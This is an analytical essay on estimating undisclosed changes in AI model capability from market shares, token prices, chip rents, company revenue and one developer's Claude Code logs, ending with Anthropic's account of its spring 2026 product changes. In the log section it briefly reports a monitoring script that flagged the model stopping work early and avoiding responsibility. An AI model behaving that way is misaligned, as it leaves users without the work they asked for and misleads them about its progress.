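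Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but less capable than frontier models, and its usage grew without an immediate decline in usage of other models. Fradkin, who studied the same launch, found no drop even for Google's older Flash model. While Grok Code Fast 1 was free, its usage also grew without displacing its rivals. Ranking new models by how much they added to total usage would have put both above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's and Grok's growth probably reflects tasks that became worth doing at a very low price.

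These comparisons share the weaknesses of any interrupted time series, and they can also miss slow substitution. Fradkin's data ended about two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared and showed no obvious effect on other models. With more data, Demirer and colleagues saw demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 flatten as Gemini 2.5 Pro grew, but they saw no clear break when that model was released.

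Customers switch companies when the price difference is large enough. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that temporary discounts in summer 2026 raised daily usage of GPT-5.6 Terra 5.6-fold and of GPT-5.6 Luna 13.8-fold. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies rather than from its own models. Nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model stayed. If some of them stayed out of habit, their usage will appear in the equation as higher model quality.

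The Sonnet launches suggest that if Anthropic improved one Sonnet without announcing it, that model's usage would probably grow at the expense of other Sonnets, leaving the family's total almost unchanged. If the model got worse, some customers would probably return to an older version. An analyst should therefore look at each model's share within its family as well as its share of the market. But the signal may be very small if a provider improves its newest model after most customers have already left the old one, because few users remain to switch.

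Programming is the best category for inferring model quality from market shares. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used programming model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Users in trivia and marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model. On average, the models used for programming were also the most intelligent, while those used for translation were the least intelligent.

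Many customers may not react to differences in price or quality. In mid-2025, about half the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of those using several sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one of them. Fradkin describes customers staying with a model that seemed worse value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more usage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost $3 per million input tokens compared with $1.25 and scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark compared with 72.9 percent. The logit equation would give Claude a much higher unobserved quality. Claude may have been better at work the benchmark did not test, but developers may also have preferred the brand or used tools designed around Claude. Market shares alone can't distinguish these explanations.

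### More valuable tasks

Customers who trust a model more may give it harder work without using it more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked for such a shift in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and estimated what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, based on real job postings. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25 percent in seven months, and that of the average session by 27 percent.

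The mix of tasks also changed over the same period. Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while the combined share of data analysis and writing doubled to about 20 percent. If fixing code is worth less than other work, this shift would raise the average even if no individual task became more valuable. But it cannot explain the whole increase. Even if fixing sessions were worth nothing and all other sessions were worth the same amount, the average would rise by only 21 percent (0.81 divided by 0.67). If other sessions were worth one and a half times as much as fixing sessions, which is more realistic, the average would rise by 5 percent.

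The estimated value of tasks also rose within each main kind of coding work, by 43 percent for building software, 34 percent for operating it and 32 percent for fixing it. All three increases are larger than the overall 27 percent, so sessions must have shifted towards less valuable kinds of work, or other kinds must have gained less. Either way, a change in the mix between these categories is not the main cause of the overall rise, though harder tasks could still have replaced easier ones within a category.

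Better models are a plausible cause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this period, and Todd describes it as clearly better than Opus 4.5 at real-world agentic tasks. But people were also learning to use the tool. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with about 5 for novices. If users became better at directing Claude, they could have attempted more valuable work with the same model. New users may also have brought different work, since management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest among users outside software.

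The measurement itself could have contributed. Anthropic calls the price estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. If newer models write longer or more polished code, the model that estimates the prices might assign a higher price to the same request. The study also left out automated runs, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. If customers automated their simpler tasks, the remaining sessions would look more valuable on average.

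Task mix probably explains only a small part of the increase, but the published results aren't enough to distinguish the effect of better models from the effect of better users. Anthropic could do so by comparing customers who switched to a new model with similar customers who did the same kind of work but kept the old one. Outsiders don't have the session records to do this.

### The falling price of a given level of performance

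A quality-adjusted price falls when a provider improves a model at the same price or charges less for the same model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run each model on benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, using price data from April 2024 to October 2025. They estimated that, among models offering the best performance for their cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

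Prices can fall without models becoming more capable, because chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking only at open models. Anyone with the right computers can host an open model, so competition should already have pushed its price close to the cost of running it. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed a price decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms. This estimate depends on the profit margins of open-model hosts having stayed similar over the period.

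Demirer and colleagues report a much faster decline: the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's class fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. They measured the price per token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of finishing a benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on a science benchmark but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

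A model's cost per task can rise even when its price per token falls. Anthropic charged 20 percent less per token for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, than for Fable 5.1. But CloudZero, citing independent testing, reported that the cost per task at maximum effort had roughly doubled. If the ratio of input to output tokens stayed the same, Fable 5.2 must have used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task. An analyst looking only at list prices would have concluded that the same work had become cheaper.

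These market-wide trends are little use for judging a single model. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that each extra point on an intelligence index was associated with a 3.9 percent higher price. But intelligence alone explained only about 10 percent of the variation in prices, and models with the same score could differ in price by a factor of nearly 100. A high price is therefore weak evidence that an untested model is capable.

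### List prices that rarely change

Closed models rarely change price, and Demirer and colleagues found that most kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale.

An analyst can infer almost nothing about capability from an unchanged price. Companies often keep the price when they release a better version, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it did so again in September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 at the same base price. Companies that don't raise prices for advertised improvements are unlikely to raise them for undisclosed ones.

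Because price changes are rare, a cut can seem more significant than it is. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes an August 2026 promotion, lasting at least three months, that cut the input price by 20 percent and the output price by a third. If the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, that trend would produce a 20 percent cut in five to seven weeks, so a cut of that size need not mean that OpenAI had switched to a cheaper, weaker version of Sol, its flagship.

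OpenAI gives another explanation for lower prices. It had Sol rewrite and optimise the low-level programs that run the model on its chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20 percent. Sol's other experiments made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. On this account, prices fell partly because the model was good enough at engineering to make itself cheaper to run. An outsider who saw only the price cut could not have told this apart from a decision to accept lower profits.

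Efficiency probably does not explain all of OpenAI's price cuts that summer. If the two efficiency gains were separate and applied equally to Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, they would have lowered its cost by about 30 percent, but its price fell by about 80 percent. Axios also points to competition from cheaper Chinese open models. OpenAI may have found other savings for Luna or decided to earn less on each token.

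### Inferring a model's size from its price

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Todd took this as some evidence that Mythos was about five times larger. The reasoning is that a model with more parameters, the numbers it learned in training, needs more computation for each token. The size estimate follows if price is proportional to cost and cost is proportional to size.

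*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) gives a simple model that shows why inferring model quality from prices can fail. It assumes a company without competitors, whose cost per token is proportional to the model's size. Customers will pay more for a better model, but the company has to lower its price to sell more tokens. It makes the most profit at a price halfway between its cost per token and the highest price any customer would pay.

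Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to produce with the old model, and the most anyone would pay for them is $8. The most profitable price is $5. If a new model is five times larger, the cost rises to $10, and if the most anyone would pay is now $40, the most profitable price is $25. But $25 is also the most profitable price if the new model still costs $2 to run and the most anyone would pay is $48. The price can therefore rise fivefold whether or not the model is five times larger. Competition should keep real companies' prices closer to costs, but Mythos had few close substitutes in April 2026.

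Anthropic's next prices make the inference look even weaker. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, or 40 percent of the price of Mythos Preview, and described Mythos 5 as an upgrade. If price tracked size, Mythos 5 would be less than half as large as the model it replaced. That is possible, since companies train smaller models to match larger ones. But Anthropic may also have found a cheaper way to serve a model of similar size, or may have set the preview's price high because computing power was scarce and only selected organisations could use it.

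Cost is also an imperfect guide to a model's size. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the cost of running them depends mainly on those active parameters. Mythos Preview could therefore have been more than five times as large as Opus 4.6 without costing five times as much to run. Its price was at most weak evidence that it was unusually large.

### Rising chip rents

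AI companies rent many of the chips that run their models, and they should be willing to pay more for each chip if better models make it more valuable. Todd argues that rents should eventually approach the value of the work a chip can do. When Todd was writing, an H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, Todd thinks the rent could rise towards typical American white-collar pay, which he puts at about $50 an hour.

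The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. Todd reports that the price of computing power had historically fallen by about 30 percent a year. If H100 rents had followed that trend, they would have been about $1.47 in March, so the actual price was roughly 60 percent higher than expected. Rents were still rising in autumn. IntuitionLabs found that the cloud provider Runpod charged $3.99 an hour for an H100 in October 2026, up from $3.29 in August.

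Better models probably contributed to the increase, but so did other factors. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes it to demand for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, wider use of open models, and AI companies spending newly raised money on chips. A company that rents chips with new investment may be betting on future models, so rents can rise before anyone has a better model. Rents can also rise because manufacturers can't produce chips quickly enough. Todd was unsure whether the increase was a blip or the start of a trend.

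The investor Tunguz sees a closer connection between chip rents and individual models. The hourly rent of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026, and he reports that every major model release since September 2025 preceded or coincided with a jump in its price. But major releases were so frequent that almost any jump would have followed one closely. Companies also rent chips before a launch they expect to be popular, which would raise rents whether or not the model turned out to be good.

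Rent indexes can also change because the mix of chips in the data changes. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group ranges from gaming cards to the most expensive data-centre chips, and each month's median covers whatever providers listed that month, so part of the increase could come from more listings for expensive chips. Over the same period, the median for chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

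An analyst should therefore follow the rent for one chip on one type of contract. Even then, the rent reflects demand from every company that uses the chip, for both training and serving customers. A rise could mean that one company has a much better model, that several have slightly better ones, or that none has improved.

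## Estimating capability from revenue growth

Revenue covers everything a company sells, so forecasters use it to track the progress of whole companies or of AI in general, whereas market shares and prices can help an analyst judge a single model. One group has fitted an equation that predicts revenue from the ECI. An analyst can invert the equation to convert a rise in revenue into ECI points, but the result depends heavily on whose revenue the analyst uses and over which months.

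### The case for revenue

Todd calls revenue the hardest measure of AI progress to game. If companies pay more for AI, it is probably doing something more useful for them. Todd expects the price of AI to be lower than its value because open models compete fiercely with paid ones, so revenue would understate how useful AI is.

Revenue has grown fast enough to suggest rapid progress. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and an annualised $1 billion in 2023, according to You and Bye. The table continues the series with You and Bye's run rates, in billions of dollars. It adds early 2026 figures from Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, and October figures from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* and the investment research site Sacra. OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and 2026 are the two companies' combined total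 minus Anthropic's.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| End of March 2026 | 25 (February) | 30 | 55 |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 (end of July) | 105 |
| October 2026 | about 50 | 80 | about 130 |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. Part of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing faster, became a larger part of the total. In 2025, OpenAI grew about 3.8-fold and Anthropic 9-fold. If both had kept those rates in 2026, the total would have grown 5.4-fold. Todd therefore wants to see whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it has little market share left to take from OpenAI.

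Revenue also measures usefulness only if customers know what they are spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If the claim is true, that one customer's accidental spending equaled more than 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

### Better models or wider use

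Revenue growth comes partly from better models and partly from diffusion, and You and Bye leave open how the two interact. Each new level of capability may start its own wave of diffusion, in which case revenue growth is a delayed sign of progress. Or customers may still be adopting AI in general. If so, growth will fade once most of them have it, even if models keep improving.

ChatGPT's launch shows how hard it is to separate the effect of better models on revenue from the effect of a more accessible product. OpenAI's revenue rose about 36-fold between 2022 and 2023, then only about threefold in 2024. GPT-4 came out during the first period and was a real advance, but OpenAI had also turned a niche product for developers into a chatbot anyone could use. You and Bye think something similar may have happened with coding agents, which reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude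 Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A small gain in capability can cause a sharp rise in revenue if it makes a whole category of work practical for the first time.

The spread of Claude to new customers explains only part of Anthropic's revenue growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which on the usual definition means that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spent about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue over 12 months rose about 13-fold, so existing customers accounted for about two thirds of the growth. Retention figures don't show whether these customers spent more because Claude had improved or because it had spread from one team to the rest of the company.

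### Forecasting full automation of coding from revenue

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses revenue as one way to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a leading AI company's coding. It calls this milestone the Automated Coder. At that point, the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The group's 2026 update fits the annualised revenue of the leading model developer, $R$, as an exponential function of the ECI, $E$:

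$$R = A \times 10^{E/15}$$

The constant $A$ sets the level, and the 15 means that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group put the ECI at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Each author guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first achieved full automation, and the fitted curve gives the matching capability level. The group's wider model then estimates when AI will reach that level. Because the forecast uses the ECI, it can account for slower data-centre construction or for AI speeding up its own development, which simply extrapolating revenue over time would miss.

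If an author sets the revenue threshold at $1 trillion, Anthropic's revenue would have to rise about 15-fold from $65 billion, which corresponds to 18 ECI points, or 14 months at the current pace. A $10 trillion threshold corresponds to 33 points, or 26 months, so a tenfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by a year.

Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the paper predicted that growth would slow soon and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, revenue would take 17 to 20 months to reach $1 trillion, instead of 14. The paper also warns that the fit ignores the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit margin. Even if neither changed, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI.

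The AI Futures Project had been more sceptical a few months earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolated industry revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight but objected that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to human-level AI. The first objection soon proved right, as combined revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic rose well above 4.1-fold in 2026.

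Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, mainly because it is clearer how much uplift full automation would require. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. He assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

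Uplift is much harder to measure than revenue, though. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, while a study by METR found only 1.04 to 1.2. The study probably underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The authors found it somewhat encouraging that uplift, revenue and METR's time horizon all gave similar dates, but they admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

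Two readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's update raised further objections to using revenue. One pointed out that if several companies have equally good models, competition can hold revenue down however capable the models become, which would make capability look too low. The other trusted revenue least of the three methods because much of it came from corporate pilot projects and computing deals that suppliers had helped to finance. Such revenue would make capability look too high.

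### Running the equation backwards

An outsider looking for a hidden capability change has the revenue and wants the capability. If revenue rises from $R_1$ to $R_2$, the equation implies an ECI change of

$$\Delta E = 15 \log_{10}\frac{R_2}{R_1}$$

Each doubling of revenue therefore corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, a factor of 7.2, which gives about 13 points. The ECI trend of 15 points a year would give about 9 over the same period. From this calculation alone, one might conclude that Anthropic had made about ten months of progress in seven, and perhaps that it was hiding some of that progress.

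The same months look quite different with other revenue figures:

| Whose revenue | Rise in run rate | Implied ECI change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion to $65 billion | 13 |
| OpenAI | $21 billion to $40 billion | 4 |
| The two combined | $30 billion to $105 billion | 8 |
| Whichever company was larger | $21 billion to $65 billion | 7 |

The combined figure is 8 points, compared with a trend of 10 over eight months, which suggests that progress was slightly slower than usual. The last row is also below the trend. It follows the AI Futures Project's definition most closely, because the project's equation uses the leading developer's revenue, and the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in spring 2026.

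If the first two rows were right, Claude would have gained about 9 points relative to OpenAI's models in seven months, nearly half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Direct evidence gives little support for a gain that large. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the ECI's existing trend. Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months, possibly because it contains more coding and agentic tasks. Claude may therefore have improved unusually fast at the work its customers pay most for, but Anthropic was also taking market share.

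### Anthropic's fast and slow quarters

Recognised revenue from a securities filing avoids most of the uncertainty in press reports of run rates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. The formula converts these to ECI gains of 5.8 and 2.5 points. The ECI's trend is 3.75 points a quarter, so capability would have grown about one and a half times as fast as usual in the second quarter and two thirds as fast in the third.

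Combining several sources gives a longer series. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives exact revenue for three of the quarters. Fortune (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* give most of the others. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is Sacra's total for the year minus its total for the first nine months.

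| Quarter | Revenue, $ million | Growth | Implied ECI change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% | 4.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% | 3.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | 2.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% | 5.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | 5.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% | 2.5 |

Growth was as slow in the last quarter of 2025 as in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, around the time You and Bye think coding agents crossed their threshold. The formula gives that quarter one of the two lowest scores in the series, because the revenue came in the following six months. An analyst using quarterly revenue to date a capability change would have been at least one quarter late.

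Averaging revenue over a quarter adds to the delay. Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion in early April 2026, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable, but its first-quarter revenue corresponds to an average run rate of $19 billion. If revenue had stopped growing on April 1, second-quarter revenue would still have been $7.5 billion, 59 percent more than in the first quarter. The formula would then have given 3 points of progress even though sales were flat throughout the quarter.

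Run rates also show growth slowing earlier than the quarterly figures do. Palazzolo calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 58 percent between the end of February and early April. It then grew by an average of about 21 percent a month over the next four months, so growth was already slowing during the quarter with the highest score.

### What slowed Anthropic's growth

Todd predicted in spring that Anthropic would not have enough computing power to keep up its growth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers stuck with usage limits and outages. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, demand has consistently exceeded the available computing power. Capacity that Anthropic rented from SpaceX came online in May and June, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison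 (2026). Some of the second quarter's growth could therefore have come from customers Anthropic previously could not serve.

A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation for the slow third quarter. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar spent on computing in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, and $1.70 in the third, according to PYMNTS. Its spending on computing must therefore have risen nearly 80 percent, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 percent. The quantity of computing probably rose by less, because $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went to short-term contracts, which cost significantly more. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides computing between customers and research, but at most 27 percent went to serving customers in the first half of the year. Customers may therefore still have faced limits in the third quarter,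 even though Anthropic was not short of new capacity.

Price cuts alone explain very little. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52 percent and the formula would have given 2.7 points instead of 2.5.

Changes in market share explain more. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. That growth corresponds to only 1 point, compared with 5.8 for Anthropic's. But the two companies' combined revenue rose by 75 percent, which corresponds to 3.6 points, almost exactly the ECI's trend. The total is approximate because the companies book cloud sales differently. On these figures, the exceptional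 part of Anthropic's second quarter was its growth relative to OpenAI.

OpenAI then recovered. Its second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $27 billion a year, and its run rate in August was above $40 billion, which suggests that it grew by about half in three months, unless the two figures include different things. Hindustan Times reports that daily use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rose tenfold after early August. Meanwhile, Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest customers, were pushing staff towards in-house tools. A shift between companies does not explain the whole slowdown, because the combined run rate rose by only about 24 percent between August and October. That is equivalent to 1.4 points in roughly two months, compared with 2.5 on the previous trend.

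Customers had also begun to control their spending. Earlier in 2026, "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, had been a craze. Evans (2026) describes how finance chiefs were then unpleasantly surprised by their Claude Code bills, and by autumn companies were imposing limits on their engineers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. If so, revenue could flatten while the model continued to improve. In April, Anthropic also stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and required them to buy extra capacity instead. Any such purchases added to second-quarter revenue without reflecting an improvement in the model.

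In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the explanation for slower revenue growth that is most closely tied to capability, which is that Anthropic's models became less competitive. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But competitiveness is relative, so if customers left Claude because a rival had released something better, Anthropic's revenue growth fell because AI had improved. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that the third quarter is seasonally weak, but the table offers little support for this, since growth in 2025 was slower in the fourth quarter than in the third.

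Anthropic's own improvements could have reduced its revenue as well. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. A customer who kept running the same tasks would therefore pay about 40 percent less. The formula would convert this drop to a loss of 3.3 ECI points, even though the customer was getting the same work done.

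Progress in frontier capability therefore probably did not slow in the third quarter. Shifts between companies, spending limits and the unusual second quarter can plausibly explain most of the fall in revenue growth, and OpenAI's record of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, suggests faster progress in 2026. A smaller slowdown at Anthropic itself is still possible.

### Why a good fit does not justify the inversion

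The AI Futures Project's equation fits past data partly because both quantities have risen steadily. Anything that grew exponentially over the same years would also fit. For example, Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, so a similar fit would give 2.7 times as many employees for every 15 ECI points. But a hiring freeze would not imply that Claude had stopped improving.

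A forecast over several years can tolerate the other causes of revenue growth if they continue roughly as before. The inversion can't, because it assigns every change in them to capability. Writing $x$ for the combined effect of computing supply, market share, adoption and pricing on the logarithm of revenue gives

$$\Delta E = 15\left(\log_{10}\frac{R_2}{R_1} - \Delta x\right)$$

The simple formula assumes that $\Delta x$ is zero. If a company doubles its customers without changing its model, and each spends as much as before, the true capability change is zero but the simple formula gives 4.5 points.

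Anthropic's quarterly series gives a rough idea of the resulting error. If the ECI rose by 3.75 points every quarter, the implied changes were typically off by about 1.4 points. Doubling that gives a margin of about 3 points either side, so the estimate becomes 2.8 to 8.8 for the second quarter of 2026 and −0.5 to 5.5 for the third. Both ranges include the 3.75-point trend. Six quarters are too few to measure the error well, so the ranges may be too narrow.

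A better estimate would also start from the trend and move only part of the way towards the revenue figure. The fraction of the way to move should equal the share of the variation in implied changes that comes from capability. If that share is 25%, which is only a guess, the estimates of 5.8 and 2.5 points become 4.3 and 3.4, and the difference between the two quarters shrinks from 3.3 points to less than 1.

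Over longer periods, temporary disturbances matter less and the main uncertainty is the 15 in the equation. A tenfold rise for every 15 points matches Anthropic's growth, but OpenAI was the larger company until spring 2026 and grew only three- to fourfold a year. If the ECI rose by 15 points in 2025, when combined revenue grew 4.7-fold, a tenfold rise in combined revenue corresponds to about 22 points. Growth in 2024 was 3.1-fold, which would give about 31. The choice changes the conclusion about 2026:

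| ECI points per tenfold rise | Implied change from $30 billion to $105 billion | Compared with a trend of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | Slower |
| 22 | 12 | Faster |
| 31 | 17 | Much faster |

An analyst should therefore report a combined rise of roughly 8 to 17 points, a range too wide to show whether progress sped up or slowed. The analyst also needs to refit the 15 whenever Epoch AI revises the index, as it did in November 2026.

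## Checking a suspected change with customer logs and test prompts

Customers have more direct evidence than market data. Their logs record what a model did on past requests, and test prompts show whether it answers differently now. In spring 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code produced an unusually detailed analysis of one customer's logs. Anthropic later explained what it had changed, so we can check the analysis against that explanation.

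### One developer's logs

By mid-April 2026, Claude users on X, GitHub and Reddit were swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out why the model seemed worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The most detailed complaint came from a GitHub account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traces to Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD. It included an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions between January 30 and April 1.

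The analysis estimated the length of the model's reasoning text. In early March, Claude Code stopped saving this text in customers' logs, but each block of reasoning still carried a signature. Signature length had a correlation of 0.97 with text length in 7,146 blocks that had both, so it could be used to estimate the length of the missing text. The median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to 720 in late February, a drop of 67 percent. After March 12 it was about 600.

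The model also read less before changing code. It read 6.6 files for each edit until February 12, but 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 to 34 percent. The estimated cost of a month's usage rose from $345 in February to $42,121 in March, although the number of prompts barely changed (5,608 and 5,701).

The figures almost certainly describe one developer's work on four projects, although TechRadar attributed the analysis to Laurenzo's company. The developer Ben Vanik published the report under his own account as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), and introduced it as Claude's work on "my extensive data". In the closing note, Claude thanks "Ben" for building the monitoring scripts. Laurenzo's statement that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences is separate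 and more anecdotal evidence.

### Missing logs and extra agents

The cost increase, though the most striking figure, is the least reliable. Vanik lists 5,608 prompts for February but only 1,498 API requests. Claude Code normally sends at least one request per prompt, and often dozens, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

Vanik's other figures support the same conclusion. He counted 72 edits to unread files up to February 12, which was 6.2 percent of all edits, and edits made up 7.1 percent of the model's actions. That implies about 16,000 actions in two weeks, but the cost table contains only about 1,600 requests for all of January and February. One request can produce several actions, but an average of more than ten is hard to believe. He warned that January's logs were incomplete but gave no such warning for February.

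He had also started running many more agents. In February he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project, and in early March he ran between five and more than ten across ten projects. He estimated that the extra sessions multiplied his requests by 5 to 10, and he blamed the rest of the 80-fold increase on the model's mistakes. But he measured neither effect, so the share he blamed on the model also includes any effect of missing logs. If February's true number of requests was ten times the recorded number, the increase was only eightfold, and the extra agents could explain all of it.

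The timing also doesn't fit a surge caused by poor quality. Vanik's busiest day was March 7, the day before the date he gave for the regression. His usage then fell because he gave up running so many agents.

The dollar amounts are too high as well. They are based on prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, three times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. At the correct prices, March's usage would have cost about $14,000. Vanik paid $400 in subscription fees in each of the two months, so anyone looking only at his bills would have seen no change.

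Reads per edit is a better measure because missing logs and extra agents do not bias it as long as the surviving sessions contain similar work. The move to ten projects may have changed the work, however. The widely quoted alert counts from Vanik's script deserve less weight. The script, which caught the model stopping early or avoiding responsibility, raised no alerts before March 8 and 173 in the 17 days after. But he wrote it in response to this behaviour, so it probably was not running during the earlier period.

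### What Anthropic had changed

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only what users saw, not how the model reasoned. He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Claude Code began letting the model set the length of its own reasoning when Opus 4.6 launched, which he dated to February 9, and it lowered its default effort setting from high to medium in early March.

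In a fuller account published on April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products and said that its API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Likely effect on usage |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Fewer reasoning tokens |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Allowances ran out faster |
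| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Fewer output tokens |

All three made the product worse, but they moved usage in different directions. The last one arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, which had a new tokenizer and a higher default effort. A customer who tracked only total tokens would have been unlikely to recognise one continuous decline in quality.

Claude Code showed users a message explaining the effort change, so that change was not strictly undisclosed, but most users kept the new default. The other two changes were undisclosed, and even Anthropic had trouble finding them. Its internal tests did not reproduce the complaints at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

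### How accurate was the analysis?

Vanik was right that something had changed. Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had worsened during the period his logs covered, and reversed the effort change after users complained.

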